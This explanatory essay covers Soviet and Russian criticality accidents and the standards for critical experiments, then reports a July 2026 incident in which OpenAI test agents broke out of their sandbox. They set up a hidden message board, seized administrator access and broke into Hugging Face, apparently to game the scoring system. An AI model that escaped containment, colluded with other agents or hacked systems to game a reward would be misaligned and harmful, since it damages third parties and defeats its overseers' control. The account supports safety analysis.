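On Friday 5 April 1968 two specialists helped build an assembly on this machine, a hollow sphere of 47.7 kilograms of enriched uranium inside a thick reflector of natural uranium. Both men, who had theatre tickets for that evening, decided to stay after working hours and repeat the assembly with one change, a polyethylene ball 11 centimetres across that filled the cavity.

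The hydrogen in polyethylene raises k, as it does in water, but the senior specialist expected the ball to have only a small effect. The experiment was meant to measure that effect, so he had no measurement to support his expectation. The laboratory's rule for such cases was "Every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical."

On this machine, following the rule meant moving the lower half of the reflector well away from the core before anyone worked on the upper half. McLaughlin and colleagues' figures imply a safe distance of about 100 millimetres, and Voloshin and colleagues give 130. In both accounts, the actual distance was 30 millimetres. The men had left the lower half where it was after the daytime assembly and did not check its position.

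The machine could not lower the 308-kilogram upper half of the reflector by remote control. The senior specialist lowered it with an overhead crane, using a hand-held controller, while his junior colleague guided it with both hands. Just before the upper half touched the core, the assembly went above prompt critical.

The reflector was descending at about 100 millimetres a second and adding about 40 dollars of reactivity a second. At that rate, the assembly went from critical to prompt critical in a fortieth of a second, while the reflector moved 2.5 millimetres. The emergency system then dropped the lower half and ended the reaction.

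The 1968 accident produced about 6 × 10¹⁶ fissions. *Criticality Measurements at VNIITF Review* (Teryokhin, Perezhogin and Sokolov, 1995) reports that the same machine had produced deliberate pulses of about this size in 1964. Presumably nobody was nearby then. In 1968 the junior specialist was standing half a metre from the assembly and the senior one 1.7 metres away. Voloshin and colleagues put their doses at about 3,000 and 800 rem. The senior specialist also worked out both doses himself, and wrote in his log that "The polyethylene contribution exceeded the expected magnitude." The junior man died three days after the accident, and the senior man after 54 days.

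They had skipped several other precautions. The instrument that should have warned them of a rising neutron count was switched off, and another counter was set to its coarsest range. The rules required a third specialist in the control room, but it was empty. A radiation safety officer should also have been present, but nobody had told him about the evening's work.

The warning instrument would probably not have saved them during the final descent. If the reactivity rose at 40 dollars a second throughout, the assembly went from a multiplication of 10 to critical in about 0.4 seconds. A working counter could have helped earlier, because the ball must have raised the multiplication as soon as it was in place. Comparing the new reading with the daytime one might have shown that the ball's effect was not small. A colleague in the control room might also have noticed the position of the lower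 reflector.

### A wrong digit at Sarov in 1997

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Criticality Accident in Sarov* (2001), Alexander Zakharov, aged 41, had carried out several hundred criticality experiments. On 17 June 1997 he was rebuilding a ball of about 44 kilograms of enriched uranium in a copper reflector, an assembly that the laboratory had measured successfully in 1972.

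He took the dimensions from the original logbook. The reflector had an inside diameter of 167 millimetres and an outside diameter of 205, but he wrote down the outside diameter as 265. This increased the calculated thickness of the copper from 19 millimetres to 49. The largest copper shells he could find were 258 millimetres across, so he used those for the lower half.

In *Evaluation of the 17 June 1997 Criticality Accident at Arzamas-16*, Klein (1998) found the same wrong figure in a list of 30 old experiments, written by Zakharov and seven others, that Sarov had sent to Los Alamos in May 1997. On 11 June Los Alamos chose this experiment as one of seven it wanted Sarov to write up for an international handbook. Klein suspects that Zakharov was repeating the experiment for this project, although the contract paid only for documenting old results.

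Calculating k from the listed dimensions before the experiment would have revealed the mistake. The list gave a multiplication of 131 with a 2-millimetre gap between the two parts, which corresponds to a k of about 0.992. When Los Alamos did the calculation after the accident, it got a k of about 1.09 with the assembly closed and 1.08 with a gap of a centimetre, so no assembly of that size could have given the recorded multiplication.

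The Chelyabinsk-70 rule about unmeasured systems would have helped Zakharov only if he had noticed the error. The thicker copper made his assembly a new system, but he believed he was repeating one that had already been measured.

Zakharov was working alone and had not completed the required paperwork. The IAEA describes a safety system in which a loudspeaker clicked as the neutron count rose, but Klein cites a statement by Russia's atomic energy minister that the audible monitor did not work properly. A working monitor might have warned him, because the extra copper would already have raised the count above what it should have been at that stage.

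Zakharov had finished the lower half, which included the whole uranium core, and was about to put the first copper shell, 8 millimetres thick, on top. It slipped from his rubber glove and fell onto the core, which went about 6.5 cents above prompt critical. The same fall would probably have been harmless with the correct reflector underneath, since the 1972 assembly had been subcritical with more copper on top and only a small gap.

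Zakharov saw a flash and felt a wave of heat. He left the hall, closed the door and told his colleagues that he expected to die. According to the IAEA, his badge recorded 4,500 rad of neutrons at the chest, and the average over his whole body was about 1,400 rad. His hands received well over 100,000 rad. He died 66 hours after the accident.

### Why the scram did not stop the reaction

The machine, FKBN-2M, had a fast scram that dropped its table if the neutron count went too high. In a remote run, the table carried the lower part of the assembly and a separate stand held the upper part, so dropping the table pulled them apart. During hand assembly, the table had to be raised, and everything Zakharov had stacked rested on it. The scram worked as designed, but it lowered the core, the reflector and the fallen shell together.

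The first spike produced about 4 × 10¹⁵ fissions according to McLaughlin and colleagues, or 2 × 10¹⁶ according to the IAEA. Even the lower figure exceeds the total in Slotin's accident, and Zakharov was standing almost as close to the assembly as Slotin had. A scram that separated the parts probably would not have saved him, but it would have ended the reaction within moments.

The reaction went on for about six and a half days. The power swung for several hours, then settled at about 480 watts, with the expanded metal holding k at 1. Any cooling would have raised k and heated the metal again. *Long-time neutron-temperature dynamics of fast-neutron systems in supercritical emergency regimes* (1999) reports experiments on this kind of behaviour, in which two pulsed reactors were left to run without further adjustment for up to 60 hours after a sudden jump above critical.

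McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the core reached 865°C, while the IAEA gives 200 to 300°C. The lower range seems more likely. Lady Godiva, the bare uranium sphere at Los Alamos, lost roughly 0.4 cents of reactivity for each degree it warmed. At that rate, a rise of about 250 degrees would have cancelled the excess reactivity in Zakharov's assembly.

Radiation kept everyone out of the hall, and anything brought close to the assembly could reflect neutrons back into it. Specialists considered chemicals, cutting tools and a controlled explosion, and tested the most promising ideas on models in a nearby building. They first sent in a robot to remove containers of other nuclear material from the hall. Then they used it with a remote-controlled crane to place a vacuum gripper over the top of the assembly. The neutron count rose about fourfold as they did this. In the early hours of 24 June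 they lifted most of the assembly out of its outermost copper shell, and the reaction stopped.

| Accident | Where people were | Fissions | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov, 9 April 1953 | In the next room | 10¹⁶ | 1 and 1.6 rad, during a later inspection |
| Sarov, 11 March 1963 | At the machine | 5 × 10¹⁵ | About 370 and 550 rem |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 5 April 1968 | 0.5 and 1.7 metres away | 6 × 10¹⁶ | About 3,000 and 800 rem, both fatal |
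| Sarov, 17 June 1997 | About half a metre away | 10¹⁹ in total, mostly after he had left | About 1,400 rad of neutrons on average, fatal |

### Why experts still worked beside the material

The machines could bring two parts together by remote control, but people still had to build those parts and maintain the equipment. Los Alamos crews loaded their machines by hand too, and had to judge for themselves whether they were within the multiplication limit.

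The need for hand work does not fully explain the three Russian accidents. In 1963 the two men needed to reach the lift, but they could have unloaded the plutonium first. In 1968 somebody had to guide the upper reflector, but the lower one did not have to be so close. Hand work was easiest to justify in 1997, because Zakharov was stacking many close-fitting shells, but the recovery crew lifted most of the assembly with a crane and a vacuum gripper. Stacking the shells that way would have been slow, and the gripper might have dropped one, but nobody would have been standing beside the assembly.

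The people in charge skipped the rules themselves. One of the two men in the 1963 accident was the head of the facility, and the senior specialist in the 1968 accident had written that evening's procedure. As in Slotin's case, a junior colleague would have found it hard to object. Zakharov was working alone, although the rules required a supervisor in the hall. A supervisor might have asked for the missing paperwork, but would also have received a large dose if the work had gone ahead.

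### Overconfidence, haste and design

The investigators of the 1968 accident concluded that the two specialists died because of overconfidence and haste. There is good evidence for this, since the men were working late on a Friday, had theatre tickets, and skipped several precautions, any one of which might have prevented the accident. The investigators also blamed "insufficient control by facility managers and health physics personnel".

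The case against Zakharov is less clear. The atomic energy ministry spoke of a "serious violation of operational rules" on the day of the accident, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (1997), and by the next day officials were blaming human error, while the assembly was still running and nobody could get near it. Klein calls Zakharov headstrong and says he was rushing to earn extra money, but Klein wrote before the official findings came out and relied on press reports and second-hand accounts. Klein also says Zakharov left out the neutron source, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues report one at the centre of the core. Zakharov did break the rule against working alone, and he trusted his copied figures too much, but miscopying a digit is a mistake that careful people also make.

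Overconfidence explains why experts skipped checks, but the design of the equipment made those lapses much more dangerous. In 1968 the crane could lower the upper reflector regardless of where the lower one was. A switch that disabled the crane until the lower half was at a safe distance would have stopped even people in a hurry. In 1963 a similar lock could have kept people away from a loaded machine while its detectors were off. The scram at Sarov in 1997 was effective only during remote runs, when the operators were behind three metres of concrete, so it could not protect somebody beside the core during hand assembly.

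In *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia*, a review of 14 accidents, Vargo (1999) also names inadequate design as the primary cause of most of them, with personnel errors and broken rules as major contributing factors. Most of the accidents happened in chemical plants, where the main fault was tanks whose shape allowed a chain reaction, so his conclusion does not carry over directly to critical assemblies.

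In January 1958, four people at the Mayak plant in the Urals had just finished a criticality experiment with uranium solution. They unbolted the tank and tipped it to drain it faster. The solution changed shape, their bodies reflected neutrons back into it, and it went critical. Three of them died within a week. They were certainly in a hurry, but a faster drain would have removed the temptation to tip the tank.

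The 1953 accident is the best evidence that design and distance mattered more than character. Like Zakharov, the operator worked alone against the rules and made a careless mistake, but he received about 1 rad. The IAEA came to a similar view after Zakharov's death, advising that places where serious accidents could happen need effective engineering controls, because nobody can be certain of preventing people from breaking procedures. It also advised laboratories to consider automating work with critical assemblies wherever practicable. Sarov stopped experiments on FKBN-2M to improve its safety. According to Klein, Russian officials also began to reconsider their objections to surveillance cameras, which could show whether anyone was working alone.

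## The rules that now govern critical experiments

The remote site at Los Alamos opened in 1947 with written regulations that allowed no exceptions. Geer and colleagues describe them as a natural reaction to the two deaths during hand assembly. Over the next two decades the laboratory made the rules less rigid. A crew could depart from a procedure if its experimental plan described the departure and the plan's approvers agreed. The laboratory also concluded that a "Safety Man", who only watched the experiment, contributed little.

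The group wanted everyone doing the work to feel responsible for safety, and feared that people would relax if they thought somebody else was handling it. This worry is reasonable, but Slotin's colleagues had left safety to him, and he was the one taking the risk. The group did require three people to sign every plan, a check that Slotin never faced.

In 1967 the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, published a general standard for critical experiments. The current edition is *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), known as ANSI/ANS-1-2000. The American National Standards Institute lists it as reaffirmed in 2024. Laboratories can choose whether to follow it, but the safety requirements for the US government's experiments in Nevada made it binding there.

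According to the standard's foreword, an accidental excursion is more likely in a critical experiment than would be tolerable in a reactor. Experimenters keep changing the assembly, and they often can't specify exact control settings beforehand because the experiment is meant to find them. The society accepts the higher risk because a critical assembly contains very little of the radioactive waste that builds up in a power reactor. Shielding and a few simple rules can therefore protect people even when an experiment goes wrong.

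### The plan and the people

Most of the detailed rules below come from the 1967 edition, which Geer and colleagues reprint in full. Everyone taking part must review the plan before the experiment begins, and at least two people must be present. If any of them doubts that a step is safe, work stops until they have resolved the doubt. The 2000 edition also requires an independent review of each new programme of experiments and puts one clearly identified person in charge of safety.

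A Los Alamos plan from April 1969 shows how specific these documents could be. The crew wanted to find the critical level of a uranium solution in a pipe surrounded by beryllium. The plan limited the first stage to a multiplication of 100. It required the crew to pour in about a litre at a time through a small opening, so that only a narrow stream could enter. If they later changed the assembly in a way that might increase its reactivity, they had to go back to the first stage.

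Slotin could not have given his impromptu demonstration under these rules. If an independent reviewer had checked that evening's procedure at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968, they might well have asked where the lower reflector was.

### The source, the counters and the scram

The assembly must contain a neutron source strong enough to give a meaningful count, and at least two instruments must show the neutron level. At the start of each day, the crew checks that every required detector responds to a change in radiation.

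A neutron source might have prevented the first Godiva accident, in 1954, by making the counters respond to the extra reactivity. But the standard allows experiments without a source if the crew already knows the reactivity effects, and Godiva's operators probably thought they knew them.

Having two counters is not enough. In the 1958 accident at Vinca, two counters agreed but had both failed in the same way. The standard also recommends promptly investigating anything unexpected, which would have included the erratic third counter.

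Each of two radiation monitors must be able to trigger a scram on its own. The scram must remove reactivity faster than any normal operation can add it, and it must work if the power fails. Such a system would have shortened the water-tank accident of June 1945. Another rule forbids a scram that significantly increases reactivity, as one did at Los Alamos in February 1951. Crews must also test the safety devices before starting each day's experiments. Such a test at Sarov in 1963 would have revealed that the detectors were not operating.

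### The limit on stacking by hand

In 1969, Los Alamos still limited stacking by hand to a multiplication of 10. Geer and colleagues thought the procedures' most important purpose was to protect the people who handled the material.

This rule would have prevented the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin, who both worked by hand far beyond a multiplication of 10. It would also have prevented the fatal accidents of 1968 and 1997 in Russia, if the men had had a working counter and stopped at the limit. Los Alamos National Laboratory still teaches the method. Its *Module 10 Hand-Stacking and Remote Approach to Critical Using the Planet Assembly* (2018) is part of a course in which students stack material by hand and then finish the approach remotely.

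Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico uses equipment that makes the limit much harder to break. Its experiments use low-enriched uranium fuel rods that can't go critical without water. The crew may "pick any two" of "fuel, water, people" (Sandia National Laboratories, 2016), so people can't be present when the fuel and water are together.

The crew loads rods by hand into an empty tank, whose drain valves are normally open. The key that closes the valves is tied to the key to the room, so nobody can be inside while the tank fills. The crew then floods the tank by remote control, counts the neutrons, drains the water and goes back in to add more rods. Sandia's calculated values of k show how little danger there is while people are in the room:

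| Stage, with 1,136 rods loaded | People in the room | k |
|---|---|---|
| Tank empty | Allowed | 0.14 |
| Water 10.7 cm above the bottom of the fuel | Excluded | 0.59 |
| Water 30.7 cm above the bottom of the fuel | Excluded | 0.90 |
| Tank full | Excluded | 0.986 |
| Tank full and control element raised | Excluded | 0.9985 |

The crew needs about 15 minutes to fill the tank but can drain it in 15 seconds. An interlock like the key system would have kept people out at Argonne in 1952.

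### Predicting the next step

The crew must also limit how much it adds at once. The 1962 rules at Los Alamos allowed each addition to reduce 1/M by no more than half. For the last part of an approach, Sandia raises its control element slowly enough to add less than 4 cents of reactivity a second. At that rate, an assembly that was already critical would take at least 25 seconds to reach prompt critical. At Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968, the descending reflector brought the assembly from critical to prompt critical in a fortieth of a second.

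Near the end, even the smallest available piece may take the assembly past critical. Crews at the Nevada site therefore predict k before they add it. Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues (2014), in *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass*, give the usual formula for metal:

k = (m/c)^0.3

Here m is the mass after the addition, and c is the critical mass the crew predicts from the last two points of its 1/M plot. The crew converts the result into dollars and checks that it is below the limit for the experiment.

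The paper reports five runs of a training exercise with thin uranium foils between plastic plates. In one run, the crew predicted from the plot that the stack would be critical at 21.6 foils, and planned to use 22. For 22 foils, the formula gives a k of about 1.0055, or roughly 69 cents above critical. When the crew added the last foil, they measured 30 cents.

In another run, the formula gives about 16 cents, but the crew measured 31. The paper calls the method conservative, yet this prediction was only about half the measured value. The error did no harm because the assembly was still far from prompt critical, but it shows why the limit has to leave room for a wrong prediction.

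Under its 1968 operating limits, Los Alamos based that margin on how much an assembly's reactivity varied between rebuilds. A crew measured the variation by taking the assembly apart and putting it back together several times. With a reliable scram, the assembly had to stay below prompt critical by at least three times that variation. If the reactivity varied by 5 cents, the crew had to stop at least 15 cents short. Without a clearly effective scram, the crew could let the power grow by a factor of no more than about 2.7 every five seconds.

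The limits for deliberate bursts were tighter still. A crew using solid uranium could go no more than one cent further above prompt critical than it had gone before. In Lady Godiva's two accidents, the reactivity had exceeded the intended level by 45 and 41 cents.

### When the count is not what the crew expected

The 1967 standard forbids any addition during a first approach to criticality until the crew has observed and understood the effects of earlier additions. This rule would have stopped the Jemima crew, who had not plotted their readings, and the Los Alamos crew who replaced the whole centre of a reactor mock-up in 1967 without measuring along the way.

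A Lawrence Livermore team followed the rule in a more recent experiment, stacking trays of plutonium plates and counting neutrons after each tray to check whether the assembly still matched the predictions. According to Newswise's *Criticality experiments enhance nuclear safety*, the assembly went critical at five trays, and the team kept it there for an hour while the neutron population slowly rose. At exactly k = 1, each chain continues indefinitely on average and the neutron source keeps starting new ones, so the count climbs in a straight line instead of levelling off.

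Comparing counts with predictions would not have prevented every accident, since the readings at Livermore in 1963 looked normal until the displaced rings fell into place.

Geer and colleagues count eight accidental prompt-critical bursts at the Los Alamos remote site in an estimated 60,000 to 70,000 startups, about one in 8,000. The group set up a safety committee in 1959 to discourage hasty work, but saw little improvement until the mid-1960s.

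### Measurements without shielding

People sometimes need to measure neutron multiplication where the material already is, in a factory or a storage vault. A separate standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Safety in Conducting Subcritical Neutron-Multiplication Measurements in Situ* (ANSI/ANS-8.6), covers this work. It applies where nothing would physically protect people from a criticality accident, so the material must always stay below critical. The current version, from 2022, keeps the 1983 text.

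*American National Standard ANSI/ANS-8.6, Safety in Conducting Subcritical Neutron-Multiplication Measurements In Situ* (McLaughlin, 1991) describes one such case at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. Workers had to assemble a unit with a thick reflector, and the assembled unit was calculated to be about 10% below critical. Specialists from the critical experiments group brought their counters and plotted 1/M during assembly. The final k was close to the predicted value.

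The standard gives primary responsibility for safety to one person with experience of such experiments. At Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, the first measurements on a liquid waste trench suggested that the buried plutonium might be close to critical, but later analysis showed that it was far below critical. That mistake caused only alarm, but the opposite mistake could have led people to disturb material that was nearly critical. McLaughlin warned in 1991 that people with the necessary experience were becoming scarce.

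### Processing plants and double contingency

Critical experiments are meant to reach the critical point, but plants that process uranium and plutonium must never reach it, and their workers often stand beside the equipment. The standard for these plants, the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear criticality safety in operations with fissionable materials outside reactors* (2014), expressly excludes critical experiments. Before a new process begins, the plant's operator must show that it will stay subcritical in normal use and in any credible abnormal situation. Plants can use less strict criteria where shielding protects the workers, as the American Nuclear Society (2026) confirmed in reply to an inquiry.

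Plants also use the double contingency principle. The NRC's version for spent fuel storage, in the US regulation *Criteria for nuclear criticality safety*, requires "at least two unlikely, independent" changes in conditions before an accident is possible. Suppose a tank would go critical only if it held too much uranium and somebody also put a reflector against it. Either mistake alone would be harmless, and the operator would have a chance to find it before the other happened.

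The two changes must be independent, because if one wrong label could cause both, the plant has only one safeguard. The chemical operator who died at Los Alamos in December 1958 seems to have had no second safeguard, since his tank already held too much plutonium and starting the stirrer was an ordinary part of the work.

Deciding whether a change is unlikely also requires judgment. Los Alamos once paid outside specialists about $20,000 to calculate the risk of an accident in one plutonium process, and they put it at less than one in a million per year. A paper in Schlesser's training course argues against doing this widely, partly because such small numbers can make people complacent. It adds that investigators of one earlier accident identified the vessel involved but still could not explain how the reaction had started. Nobody could have calculated the probability of that accident beforehand.

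McLaughlin and colleagues list 22 accidents in processing plants up to 2000: 13 in the Soviet Union or Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. All but one involved solutions or wet mixtures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020). Liquids are harder to control than solids because they can leak or flow into a vessel with a dangerous shape. The accidents killed nine people, including three at Mayak in January 1958 who were emptying a tank after a criticality experiment.

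The United States had six of these accidents between 1958 and 1964, and the Soviet Union had nine between 1957 and 1965, about one a year in each country. Only five happened worldwide from 1970 to 2019, an average of one every ten years. The last was at the JCO fuel plant in Japan in September 1999.

The society credits the decline to its standards, better equipment, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons from accidents. It is hard to say how much each contributed, or whether changes in the amount of work also mattered. The timing supports the general explanation, because the accident rate fell sharply after the early accidents led the major American plants to hire criticality safety specialists.

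### Where critical experiments continue

The National Criticality Experiments Research Center in Nevada has taken over the work of the old Los Alamos site. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which runs it, calls it the country's only general-purpose facility for critical experiments and one of the few still operating in the world. It has four critical assemblies, including Comet, the lift that Los Alamos was already using in the 1950s. Only one, Godiva-IV, is designed to go above prompt critical. Sandia runs more specialised experiments with fuel rods in water.

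Much of the recent work in Nevada is for companies designing small reactors. Many of these designs use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, which is more than ordinary power reactors use but far less than the weapons material in the early experiments. Few experiments with this uranium are benchmarks, meaning they are documented in enough detail to test a calculation against. Thompson and Cutler (2025), in *Deimos and other HALEU Critical Experiments at NCERC*, count only 21 benchmarks with fuel enriched to 10 to 20%. Only two of them used fuel made of tiny coated particles, which several of the new designs need.

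Los Alamos built a test assembly called Deimos to help fill this gap and first ran it in 2024. *The Deimos Testbed* (Brain, Cutler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a three-foot cube of graphite with a separate cylinder in the middle. Operators insert the cylinder by remote control to make the assembly critical, and they can swap in a different cylinder to test other materials.

In April and May 2026 the laboratory used Deimos to test ZiaCore, a small reactor design. Nuclear News' *LANL’s ZiaCore microreactor reaches criticality* (2026) reports that it went critical at high temperature and almost no power. In March, Thompson's *National Criticality Experiments Research Center Overview* (2026) described a plan to heat the experiment electrically to more than 800°C. Electric heating lets designers measure how temperature changes k without running a reactor at enough power to heat itself.

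The new work has also led to a change in the rules. While reviewing an experiment plan, federal officials in Nevada noticed that the experiment might not meet the standard's shutdown margin, which is how far below critical an assembly must be when it is off. The 2000 edition defines shutdown as at least one dollar below critical. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *NNSS Report for December 2025* (2026) says that the site's safety requirements did not permit exceptions to the standard's margin. On 5 November 2025 the officials changed the requirements so that they could approve exceptions. Los Alamos and an industry partner carried out a zero-power experiment in December under an approved plan.

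An exception of this kind is much safer than an improvised one, because officials outside the laboratory have to examine it first. But it makes safety depend more on their judgment. A smaller shutdown margin also matters most when people go back into the room.

Computers have taken over much of the work of estimating critical masses. In 1946, an Oak Ridge team built a critical assembly from uranium cubes, and by 1985 a computer model of it gave a k of 0.999, very close to the true value of 1. Plants now rely on such calculations for equipment that nobody would want to test near the critical point. The standard for plants requires them to validate the calculation method, and critical experiments provide most of the data for doing so.

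The calculations are less reliable for materials without good data. For the foil exercise in Nevada, a simulation predicted a critical stack of 20.2 foils, but the five sets of measurements gave estimates between 21.5 and 23.4. The modellers had no data on how slow neutrons scatter in that particular plastic, so they used figures for polyethylene. The prediction was too low, which is the safe direction, but the same kind of gap in the data could also make a prediction too high.

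## The OpenAI capability test that reached Hugging Face, July 2026

AI developers cannot calculate from a model's design whether it can break into a computer system, so they have to test it. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack. During the test, the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

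### Why developers test for dangerous abilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as hacking a company or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results help a developer decide which safeguards the model needs, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring.

Developers often turn off some of a model's safeguards for the test to try to find the most it can do. A model that refuses to attack a computer scores zero, even if it could have succeeded. That score would be misleading if a user later found a way around the refusals, or if someone stole the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and removed its safeguards.

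Evaluators can still underestimate what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that they can probably get more out of a model than amateur attackers can, but perhaps not as much as a hostile state. Evaluators also have an advantage over ordinary users because they have more access to the model, but not over anyone who steals the weights. Experts already thought in 2024 that a determined state could steal them.

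Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer works out how a future model could cause harm, identifies weaker abilities that should appear first, and designs tasks to detect them. If a model succeeds at these tasks, the developer stops development or release until it has adequate precautions. This only works if the weaker abilities appear well before the dangerous ones, just as adding plutonium in small steps is only safe if no single step goes past the critical point.

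The procedure also assumes that the test itself is safe. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this. *Managing risks of our own work*, by ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, explained that people supervised the team's later experiments and that the models were not capable enough to get around this supervision, but that this might change.

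### The test and its 198 unsolved tasks

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks based on real security flaws in widely used software, including a component of web browsers and the core of the Linux operating system (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *ExploitGym*). It tests AI agents, which are models that can take many actions in a row with software tools. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack on a copy of the program. To prove the attack works, the agent must retrieve a secret code. A second AI system then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw or took a shortcut.

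In May 2026, with safeguards off and two hours for each task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The best model solved less than a fifth of the test, so the test could still measure much stronger models.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it now sells, and on a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to the research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

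OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking, since they would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products do. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server shared by many tests and training runs. OpenAI did not intend agents working on different tasks to communicate.

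None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible. The agents found a way to communicate, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from these 198, which make up 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

A test of a model's upper limit needs some tasks that are too hard for it, because a perfect score would only show that the limit is higher. But nobody knew which of the 198 tasks were very hard and which were impossible. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that they turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked.

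### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that was impossible because it required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note on the shared server asking other agents for it. More agents found these notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission.

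An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. However, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security problems in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the shared server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

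This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the accident. The alarm had worked, the responders had identified the right test, and the intrusion at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. OpenAI's account of that day does not explain the decision. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so the staff may have found it hard to tell when the agents had gone too far.

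The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained unauthorised administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it, blocked the route to administrator control and restricted the requests that agents could send. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker and, on 7 July, resumed its cyber tests.

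The repairs fixed the weakness OpenAI had found, but the company put the same research model back on the same test, with the same unsolved tasks. Part of that model's training had taken place while agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Agents were on the internet again early on 8 July and set up a new message board later that day.

### The intrusion and its discovery

From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's services. They ran their own code on 41 servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used accounts on several other services.

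Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it found that the software it distributes was clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses AI to sort through security signals. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used a freely downloadable model on their own computers to investigate the attacking models, which had been running with many of their safeguards off.

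Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Agents were also attacking OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of research computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An alert about unusual activity that day finally led to a full investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same event.

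When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network. OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and did not realise until a week after it ended that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's server in its investigation, so it might eventually have made the connection without OpenAI's help.

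### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR (which grew out of ARC's testing team) and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

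The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The investigators disagreed with the usual explanation that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without solving it.

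OpenAI's August account largely agrees. Most of the agents already had the right code but reasoned that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it. The published version of ExploitGym makes this check, but OpenAI's internal version did not. The intrusion therefore could not have improved the agents' scores.

Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI's version checked only the code, it would presumably have marked cheated answers as correct and overstated how well the models could do the intended tasks.

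OpenAI calls this kind of cheating reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. The company found that it had sometimes rewarded such behaviour by mistake. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. This kind of cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Some agents declined to join the July attack because they judged it unethical.

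### Which safeguards could have stayed on

OpenAI had to turn off its hacking filters to run the test, but it could have kept other protections. It already monitored the written reasoning of many models during training and of most agents that wrote code for its staff, but not of the agents in these tests. Monitoring would not have stopped these agents from attempting the tasks.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Detection alone would not have been enough, as staff had investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

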